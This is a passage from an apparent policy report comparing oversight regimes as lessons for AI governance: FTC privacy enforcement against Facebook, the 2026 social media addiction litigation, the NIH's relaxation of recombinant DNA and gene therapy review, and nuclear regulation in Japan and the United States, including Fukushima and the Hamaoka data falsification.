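Without a privacy law, the FTC used its general power, dating from 1938, to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A website that published a privacy policy and then broke it had deceived its customers. In 1998 the agency brought its first internet privacy case on this theory, against GeoCities, which hosted people's home pages. But a company that promised very little was harder to pursue. The FTC also usually couldn't fine a company for a first deception. It had to obtain an order, usually through a settlement, and could seek penalties only if the company later violated that order.

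The FTC had few staff to oversee the internet. In 2019 it told Congress that about 40 of its employees worked full time on privacy and data security, compared with about 500 at Britain's data protection office. The whole agency, which also polices mergers and ordinary fraud, had about 1,100 employees, down from about 1,700 in the late 1970s. Most of that decline came in the 1980s, before the web existed. The FTC's oversight of the internet was therefore limited from the start, and growing trust in websites does not explain it.

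### Facebook under an order, 2011 to 2019

Facebook is the best test of whether this arrangement could work, because the FTC caught the company early. In November 2011, when Facebook had more than 800 million users, the agency accused it of repeatedly breaking its privacy promises. For example, a 2009 change to Facebook's settings made public the friend lists that some users had marked private. Facebook had also told users that apps could access only the data they needed, when the apps could access nearly everything.

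Facebook settled without paying a fine. The order, which became final in 2012, barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to run a comprehensive privacy program and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the work. It hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

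While this order was in force, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan ran a personality quiz on Facebook that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on as many as 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. After *The Guardian* reported on the firm in December 2015, Facebook asked Kogan and the firm to certify that they had deleted the data, but did not tell the affected users.

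PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance of protection. That period began months after Kogan collected most of the data, but it included all of Facebook's first response. The assessment mainly tested whether the controls that Facebook's management had described were operating, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the design was the problem. Kogan had gathered the friends' data through a feature that Facebook openly offered to developers.

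The FTC opened an investigation in March 2018, after newspapers published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty the agency had obtained. Under the settlement, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally, and the assessor could no longer rely mainly on what managers said. The FTC could obtain the penalty only because of the 2012 order, which is the best evidence that the order was useful.

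The penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the company had already warned investors to expect a cost of up to $5 billion. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, objecting that it did not change Facebook's business of collecting data for advertising and that it released the company from other claims the agency had not fully investigated.

The FTC's failure here resembles the FAA's with Boeing, since both agencies relied on the company's own account of a risky design. But the FTC had relied on Facebook's account from the start, because it had never had independent access to the company's systems.

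### When trust rose and fell

Reliance on the internet, measured by use, rose quickly. The Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults were online in 2000 and 84 percent in 2015. In its surveys, the share of Americans who said technology companies had a positive effect on the country was 68 percent in 2010 and 71 percent in 2015, but 50 percent by 2019. Gallup asked a somewhat different question and found that favorable views of technology firms fell from 46 percent in 2019 to 34 percent in early 2021.

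The light rules came before the trust, so trust cannot explain why Congress and the White House chose them. Trust may help explain why the rules lasted, because politicians had little to gain by regulating internet companies while most Americans thought well of them. But Congress had already declined to pass a privacy law in 2000, when half the country was still offline.

The return of regulation fits the surveys better. Most of the major new laws came after 2019, and so did the American trials. But the European Commission proposed its strict data protection law in January 2012, when American opinion of technology companies was still high, though American polls are only a rough guide to European opinion. In the United States, distrust did not produce a comprehensive federal law, and Pew found no steady growth in demand for regulation. The share of Americans who wanted more regulation of major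 technology companies was 51 percent in 2018, 56 percent in 2021 and 44 percent in 2022.

### New laws in Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied since August 2023 to the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess how their services could cause harm and pay for an outside audit. They must also reduce the risks they find and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine platforms that break these rules up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual revenue.

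The Commission issued the first fine in December 2025, two years after opening the case. It fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for selling "verified" badges in a way that misled users, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers. The last two violations made it harder for outsiders to see what was happening on the platform, an ability the FTC had lacked at Facebook.

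Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gave similar powers to Ofcom, the existing broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Sites have had to protect users from illegal content since March 2025 and to shield children from pornography and other harmful material since July 2025. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's first fines were much smaller, including £20,000 for the message board 4chan and £1 million for a company that ran pornography sites. Fines on small operators do not show whether Ofcom can change how the largest companies behave.

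Australia went further in December 2025, when it required major social media platforms to keep out children under 16. The companies had removed about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January, so they were able to act on a large scale, but that total doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts or moved to other services.

### The American trials

In the United States, the pressure came mainly through the courts. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reported in August that technology companies had so far avoided major federal regulation but now risked heavy penalties in court. To get around Section 230, the plaintiffs mostly sued over the platforms' design and the companies' failure to warn people about it, rather than over what users had posted.

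Two juries ruled against Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, within a day of each other in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had committed thousands of violations of the state's consumer protection law. Fortune (2026) reported a penalty of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and ordered them to pay $4.2 million and $1.8 million respectively, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June and rejected the companies' Section 230 defense (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)). Meta appealed.

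On August 10 a federal appeals court let more than 3,000 similar suits continue, Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reported. The court ruled only that the companies had appealed too early. It did not decide whether Section 230 protects a platform's design, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs. A higher court could still rule that it does.

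Meta settled its largest case on August 26, a week into a federal trial, agreeing to pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, lists the changes Meta accepted for children's accounts, including a firm daily time limit, no push notifications during school hours and stronger age checks. The payment was about 8 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, close to the share that Facebook had paid in 2019. A federal judge approved the deal after pressing the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

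Another Los Angeles case, brought by two teenagers, ended before opening statements. TikTok and YouTube settled first, then Meta, and finally Snap, the maker of Snapchat, on November 2. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the terms are confidential. Such settlements compensate the plaintiffs but make the public less likely to see the companies' internal documents.

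These cases recovered far more money than the FTC did, and the settlement with the states also changes the product. But courts act after the harm, and a verdict on one person's injuries is weak evidence about the effects of social media on children in general. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told reporters that it was still unclear which features did the most damage, and that the evidence on any single feature would be weaker than the evidence on the features combined.

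### The case for light rules

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that the internet's early development may be a "best-case scenario" for a partnership led by private companies. The American government paid for the early research and was one of the first customers, then let engineers develop the network as they chose. It handed the network over to private operators in 1995. Engineers settled technical standards through open discussion, and anyone could build a new service without asking permission.

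Light rules also protected speech. Without Section 230, a site that hosts millions of posts would have a strong reason to delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit, including true accusations against powerful people. Soon after Congress created the exception for sex trafficking in 2018, Craigslist closed its entire personals section rather than risk liability. Federal auditors later found that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once by early 2021.

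There is also good evidence that rules can keep out new firms. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store before and after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. They estimated that about a third of the apps left the market and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared were presumably careless with people's data, so not all of the decline was a loss. But legal costs are harder for a start-up to bear than for a large company, which can spread them over billions of users.

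*History's message about regulating AI*, from Brookings, gives the usual reply that innovators make the rules at first because they understand the technology before anyone else does, and that this is acceptable only until their rules start to harm the public. The internet had been a collection of small experiments, but by the 2010s a handful of companies held most of the personal data, and an exemption meant to help newcomers was also protecting those companies.

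The case for regulation is stronger for privacy than for speech. A law limiting what Facebook could tell app developers about a user's friends would not have required anyone to delete a post. Congress had regulated the data of children under 13 since 1998, and the internet had kept growing. So the argument for Section 230 can be right without justifying either the lack of a general privacy law or an FTC privacy staff of 40.

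### The price of acting late

Vermeer uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet see what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change. Vermeer thinks different early choices would have brought different problems, so he does not conclude that governments should have kept more control in the 1990s.

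Some of the costs that came later are easy to count. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that Ofcom would spend about £169 million by early 2025 preparing and starting its new system. Meta's settlement with the states cost more than 70 times as much, although Meta was paying both for alleged past harm and to end the trial.

The cost of redesigning a product that people already use is harder to estimate. After the New Mexico verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid fined Meta another $567 million in August 2026 and ordered changes for users under 18. He limited them to 90 hours a month, restricted their use of AI chatbots and barred unconnected adults from messaging them. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta must work out which of its users are children and which are in New Mexico. However, the 1998 children's privacy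 law prevents the court from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13, even to check their ages. The order has no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

The judge did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or algorithmic recommendations, the features plaintiffs have attacked most often. He reasoned that other platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. A regulator with authority over the whole industry could have applied one rule to every company, and could have done so before competitors had all built their businesses around the same features.

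Institutions have also come to depend on the companies. More than 1,600 American school districts sued social media companies in 2026, saying that the platforms had harmed students and disrupted schools. The Breathitt County district in Kentucky settled in May, shortly before its trial. Boninger (2026) found in *Taken for a Googley Ride* that the district's agreement with Google entrenched the company's products in its schools and released Google from responsibility for future harm to people in the district. Boninger warned that hundreds of other districts might be offered the same terms.

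## Genetic engineering: oversight relaxed on purpose, 1974 to 2019

Genetic engineers asked for rules before their work had hurt anyone, whereas Congress and the White House mostly did not regulate the internet until the harm was clear. Officials then removed most of the rules for laboratory work within six years. They did so in public and gave written reasons, so this history is a good test of whether relaxing oversight can be justified.

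Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, typically by inserting a gene from one species into a small loop of bacterial DNA. A bacterium given this loop copies the foreign gene each time it divides and may also make the gene's product, such as human insulin.

### The pause and the first rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned to object that *E. coli*, the bacterium Berg's laboratory worked with, also lives in the human gut. The worry spread, and in July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, although they had no evidence of actual harm.

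About 150 scientists from 15 countries met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the suspected risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had already set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at the request of Berg's group. The committee turned the Asilomar principles into detailed rules, which NIH issued in June 1976.

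The rules banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the lowest level as an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The rules also required biological containment, which meant using microbes that survive poorly outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a harmless strain of *E. coli*. Riskier work required further weakened versions, such as ones sensitive to sunlight.

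NIH could enforce the rules only by withholding money. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines because he feared inflexible laws and a confusing mix of local restrictions, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

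Some cities made their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board recommended allowing the research with a few restrictions beyond NIH's, and the city agreed in February 1977. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues from such cases that scientists' self-policing was only a small part of how the country governed the technology. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, so its stricter rules evidently did not drive the research away.

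### How NIH relaxed the rules

Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* says the rules needed revision within six months. Molecular biologists had written them without enough advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules, and revising them took two and a half years.

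In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a pathogen. NIH held further meetings on viruses and plant diseases, where the risks were less clear. In July 1978 it published its proposed changes with the reasons for them, mailed the document to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. The relaxation then went ahead in steps, which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, sets out:

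| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; the least risky classes exempt |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments; many researchers had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more experiments; simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts exempt |
| April 1982 | Rules simplified, but still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

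About 80 percent of studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption took most of the research out of the rules.

The 1978 revision let anyone propose further changes. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the committee met, the committee debated it in public, and NIH then published its decision. The revision also made the overseers more independent of the researchers. The committee, originally 14 scientists, grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public health or the environment. Each institution's biosafety committee, which checks such research, had to include two people from outside the institution.

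In 1981 two scientists proposed making the rules voluntary. One of them, David Baltimore, had helped organize the Asilomar meeting. The committee considered several versions of the proposal, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory.

A clean record under strict rules was weak grounds for relaxing those rules, as with the boilers inspected every year. The case for exempting E. coli K-12 was stronger because it also drew on what experts knew about how bacteria cause disease. NIH also paid for experiments to test the risk. These began before the 1978 revision and expanded under a formal plan in 1979.

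Critics thought NIH had interpreted those experiments too favorably. In the best known, researchers inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, into weakened K-12 and tested whether the bacteria could infect animals. The environmental magazine Grist, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, reports that scientists planning the tests had worried about how the results would look. One called them "molecular politics, not molecular biology." Some test animals did develop tumors, yet NIH presented the results as reassuring. A member of the advisory committee also objected in December 1979 that supposedly disabled bacteria had survived in people better than predicted, and that nobody had run the more demanding tests with wild strains.

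These were fair objections to exempting K-12 in 1979, and NIH did not grant the full exemption until 1981. The later record supports the exemption. In 1983 Talbot pointed to millions of genetically altered bacterial clones in thousands of laboratories, with no demonstrated hazard. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, wrote in a 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the research had turned out to pose no unique dangers. He estimated that the early caution had delayed it by two or three years at most.

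### From bacteria to patients

By about 1982 the committee had nearly finished its original job, and it took on a new one, reviewing trials in which doctors put genes into patients to treat disease. Walters led a group that drew up more than 100 questions for researchers to answer, years before anyone proposed a trial. The first approved treatment trial began in 1990.

At first the committee reviewed every trial in public and recommended to the NIH director whether it should proceed. Each trial also needed permission from the FDA, which reviewed it in private. As researchers submitted more and more similar proposals in the early 1990s, they complained about the duplicate reviews.

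In 1995 NIH limited full review to novel trials. By then the committee had approved 149 trials, and many of the feared risks had not appeared, Amy Patterson (2000), head of NIH's biotechnology office, later told a Senate subcommittee. In July 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee and leaving all approvals to the FDA, which had the legal authority (Federal Register, 1996). After public opposition he kept the committee, but from October 1997 it could only advise.

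The committee's public reviews became rarer. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) reports that the committee publicly reviewed 100 percent of proposed trials in 1992, 37 percent in 2002 and 20 percent in 2012. The share was even lower in 2000, at about 10 percent, according to NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). The share rose again after a patient's death.

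### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase, an enzyme that helps the body remove ammonia. People with the partial form can often manage it with a low-protein diet and drugs, although Steinbrook notes that this treatment is hard to follow and only partly effective. In September 1999 Gelsinger joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers infused the artery leading to his liver with an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, modified to carry a working copy of the enzyme's gene. He died four days later, apparently the first person killed by gene transfer itself.

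The FDA stopped the trial and in January 2000 suspended all human research at the university's gene therapy institute. The lead researcher, James Wilson, owned stock in the company developing the treatment, according to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*. The FDA accused Wilson of several violations, and in 2005 he agreed to five years of restrictions on his human research. The university paid the government $514,000, Distillations reports.

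The Pennsylvania researchers had reported the death to NIH at once, as the rules required. NIH then asked everyone using adenoviruses in trials for their safety data. The responses described 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which NIH had never seen, according to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*. Researchers had therefore reported only 39, less than 6 percent, on time. NIH later raised the total to 970 (California Healthline's *Human Trials*).

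A serious adverse event is any death, hospitalization or similar setback during a trial, whatever the cause, and many of the patients were already gravely ill, so these numbers do not mean that gene therapy had harmed hundreds of people. An NIH working group reviewed data from more than 70 adenovirus trials with over 1,200 participants and recommended that such research continue with greater caution. But NIH could not have spotted any dangerous pattern in the reports it was missing.

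### Whether review had decayed

Researchers probably began failing to report serious events to NIH well before the committee lost its approval power in 1997. Their duty to report these events had not changed since the first trials, and the 691 events went back seven years, according to Distillations, to a time when the committee still had to approve every trial. The totals do not show whether the problem got worse after 1997.

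NIH's powers had always been poorly suited to this job. Its main sanction was to restrict or withdraw an institution's funding, which was a drastic response to late reports. Many researchers sent their reports to the FDA, but the law required the FDA to keep them confidential. By late 1999 some companies were marking their reports to NIH as confidential too, which kept the committee from discussing them in public (*NIH: Report all adverse events in gene studies*). According to California Healthline, officials told a Senate hearing in February 2000 that staff shortages had made them rely on scientists' written reports instead of on-site inspections.

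Oversight also decayed in some ways. The working group that NIH set up after Gelsinger's death thought the committee's loss of approval power had probably made people less willing to serve on it and had led researchers to think its advice was unimportant. Researchers could enroll patients in a novel trial before the committee had discussed it. Committee members told the working group that they cared more about closing this gap than about regaining a veto. NIH closed the gap in 2000 by moving the committee's review ahead of the local approvals that every trial needed.

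The missing reports also weaken the case for the changes of 1995 and 1997. NIH narrowed its review partly because the feared harms had not appeared, but it was not receiving much of the information that would have revealed them. Patients still had some protection, because the FDA had more of the reports and could still stop a trial. But NIH had less reason to relax its review of these trials than to exempt K-12.

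### The end of case-by-case review

In 2013 NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, whether the committee still needed to review individual trials. The Institute found that many of the concerns behind the committee's creation had eased. Its advice, in the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014), was to limit public review to exceptional cases. A trial would qualify only if other regulators could not review it adequately and it met at least one of three conditions:

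- it used a gene, a delivery method or a vector (the carrier that takes the gene into cells) never before tried in people
- its safety data came from a new and unproven laboratory or animal model
- it carried possible toxic effects that were not widely known

The NIH director could also select trials that raised serious social or ethical concerns. One proposal that would have qualified was to inject an untested gene into the fluid around the spinal cord of children with a fatal nerve disease. The Institute wanted NIH to keep registering every trial and comparing adverse events across them.

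In April 2019, NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials altogether, along with the requirements to register trials and report adverse events to NIH. The FDA still reviews every trial, and local biosafety committees still review those at institutions covered by NIH's rules. NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee. It now advises the NIH director on the scientific, safety and ethical issues that new biotechnologies raise.

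The strongest argument for the change was that the FDA remained as a capable regulator. It had reviewed hundreds of gene therapy proposals and had shown it would intervene. In 2003 it temporarily halted trials that used one class of virus in blood stem cells, and eased the restrictions later that year, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014). By 2019 it had approved its first gene therapies, based on full clinical trials.

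The main loss was openness, because the committee had been the only body that reviewed these trials in public, with transcripts that patients and other scientists could read. Walters argued in 2000 that this openness mattered if the aim was to inform the public and protect patients as well as to speed up new products. The Institute's plan would have kept public review for the least familiar trials with little added burden, so the FDA's competence does not fully justify NIH's decision to end that review.

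Growing public trust explains little of this relaxation. NIH began loosening the laboratory rules while Congress was still debating new laws, and public opposition saved the committee in 1996. The pressure to relax came mostly from scientists, who found the rules slow and had good evidence that many were unnecessary.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

The evidence that justified exempting K-12 does not apply to experiments that could make a dangerous germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. The government tightened its rules for this work, often called gain-of-function research, long after it had relaxed those for ordinary genetic engineering. In 2014 it paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review, and in 2024 it issued a broader policy.

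The American rules in 2026 are based on an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, a deadline the office missed. It also called for a plan to cover research without federal funding, which Congress had tried and failed to regulate in 1977.

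## Nuclear power in Japan and the United States

Unlike the accidents that genetic engineers feared in the 1970s, reactor meltdowns have happened, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Japan and the United States have both run dozens of reactors for decades, and their regulators have worked under very different levels of public confidence in nuclear power as it rose and fell.

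### Japan's safety agency before 2011

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an investigative commission independent of the ministries. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and published its findings in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012).

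NAIIC concluded that the industry had captured its regulator, NISA. The agency lacked expertise, and the utilities' lobbying federation bargained with it over new rules. In one case NISA told the utilities that they did not need to plan for a station blackout, in which a plant loses its AC power, and then asked them to write the justification. The investigators had to use their legal powers to get evidence of this from NISA.

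Officials and utilities had also assured the public for years that nuclear safety was guaranteed, so any major upgrade seemed to contradict them. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, acknowledged this in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). Its managers had believed that admitting a need for better protection against severe accidents would make it hard to explain why the existing plants were safe enough. They feared that opponents would use the admission in court to cancel a plant's permit, and that long shutdowns would follow. The utilities therefore opposed binding rules. After floodwater cut the power at a French plant in 1999, TEPCO studied why the flood wall had failed, but not what would happen if one of its own plants lost all power.

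NISA and the utilities gave these assurances to calm a worried public, so the assurances are not evidence that people trusted nuclear power. In a Japanese government survey in 2009, about 60 percent of respondents wanted the country to expand nuclear power, but 54 percent said they felt uneasy about its safety. NISA and the utilities also avoided upgrades, partly because an upgrade might worry people more.

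### The tsunami warnings

Fukushima Daiichi's reactor buildings stood about 10 meters above the sea. The original designers had assumed a tsunami of 3.1 meters, and by 2008 the plant was ready for one of 5.7 meters. The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) reports that NISA and several utilities had discussed the possibility of a higher wave at a study session after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. A paper from August 2006 recorded that a 14-meter wave could flood the turbine buildings and disable the power equipment.

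In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a large earthquake off Fukushima could send waves of 8.4 to 15.7 meters toward its plants, Japan Press Weekly reported. Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, learned of the result that June. He approved a plan to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its method for estimating tsunamis, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). The board never discussed the figures, and TEPCO did not move its emergency generators to higher ground.

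TEPCO defended this as a trial calculation. A spokesman explained in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* that the company had borrowed the model of an 1896 tsunami from farther north because no such tsunami had occurred off Fukushima. The uncertainty was real, and asking outside engineers to examine the method was reasonable, but TEPCO took no precautions while it waited. NAIIC also found that power companies had been improperly involved in drawing up the Society's existing method, which NISA had accepted without checking.

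NISA did not receive the 2008 figures until March 7, 2011, but it already knew enough to act. In 2009, TEPCO briefed it on new research into a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in the ninth century. NISA also knew that the company had no protection against a wave that reached the level of the plant. It issued no specific instructions, told the public nothing about its evaluations and kept no records of them.

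TEPCO delayed earthquake upgrades in the same way. Under guidelines from 2006, it was supposed to finish rechecking its plants by June 2009. The company moved its own deadline to January 2016, and NISA did not require it to finish sooner. By March 2011, TEPCO had added none of the reinforcements it knew it needed at the three oldest reactors.

On March 11 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 14 meters. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

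NAIIC called the disaster "manmade." But in 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan held that the state was not liable, because it could not find that an order from the minister would have prevented the accident or a similar one. The actual tsunami was larger than the forecast one and came from a different direction, so a sea wall designed for the forecast one might not have stopped it. The ruling makes it less certain that better regulation would have saved the plant, but it doesn't excuse the regulator, which knew of the danger and didn't ask for any action.

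### The regulator created in 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a five-member commission outside the industry ministry. According to the NRA, the old system had two major gaps. Binding rules did not cover severe accidents, and the government could not legally apply new requirements to existing plants. The 2012 law closed both gaps, so every reactor had to pass a new review before restarting.

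The NRA has used its powers. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant because of security failures, a ban that lasted more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might run beneath it. By September 2026 only 15 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident had restarted, and 17 were still under review, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

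Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has lost some of its power over aging reactors. The 2012 reforms generally limited a reactor to 40 years, with one possible extension of 20. In 2023 the government moved decisions on operating life to the industry ministry, which can now exclude years a reactor spent shut down from the limit. One of the NRA's five members voted against the change. The NRA still inspects old reactors and can stop an unsafe one, but the ministry, which promotes nuclear power, has regained some control over how long they run.

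### Falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric Power's only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, stands on the coast southwest of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of its reactors. To pass the review, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might have to withstand.

Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average. Its employees had instead picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Too few documents survived for the lawyers to judge the other 17.

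The lawyers dated the start of the falsification to 2012 at the latest. It may have begun after a 2009 earthquake shook one of Hamaoka's reactors beyond its design limits, but this claim comes from a single unnamed source in The Mainichi's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026). Senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised inside the company in 2019 and 2021.

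The NRA learned of the problem from a whistleblower. It investigated for months and suspended the review in December 2025 (ABC News, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors*, 2026). Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September 2026, and the company withdrew its applications. In November it submitted a reform plan to the industry minister and announced penalties for seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). Japanese media reported on December 1 that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories (张, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026). The authorities expected to penalize Chubu by the end of the year.

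The NRA did much better than NISA had, because it acted on a warning before the reactors could restart. But it had been reviewing Hamaoka for about a decade and did not catch the fraud itself. Like the FAA with Boeing's flight-control software, it depended on the company's account of its own analysis. Examining the 20 waves more closely might not have helped, since Chubu's deception was in how it chose them. The NRA would have needed to see the complete set of simulations or run its own.

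The strict review also gave the company a motive to cheat. Top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the permit team over the delays.

### The American split and Three Mile Island

The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation 38 years before Japan did. The Atomic Energy Commission had handled both since 1954, and by the early 1970s critics accused it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. In 1977 the NRC authorized resident inspectors, who work full time at a single plant.

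The new structure did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and confusing instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission blamed both the NRC and the industry. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes the accident as an example of normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. Operators had long handled small faults with informal workarounds, which hid how far daily practice had drifted from the written procedures.

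The NRC also had a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators there made a similar mistake. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not sent them when the valve at Three Mile Island failed.

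After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year. It required better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and increased the number of resident inspectors. Public support fell, and by the early 1980s more Americans opposed new plants than favored them. Oversight grew stronger as trust declined, as we would expect if trust weakens oversight. But the accident had also revealed specific dangers, and a competent regulator would have tightened its rules in response even if public trust had not fallen.

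### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. NRC analysts later estimated the chance of core damage during the preceding year at about 6 in 1,000.

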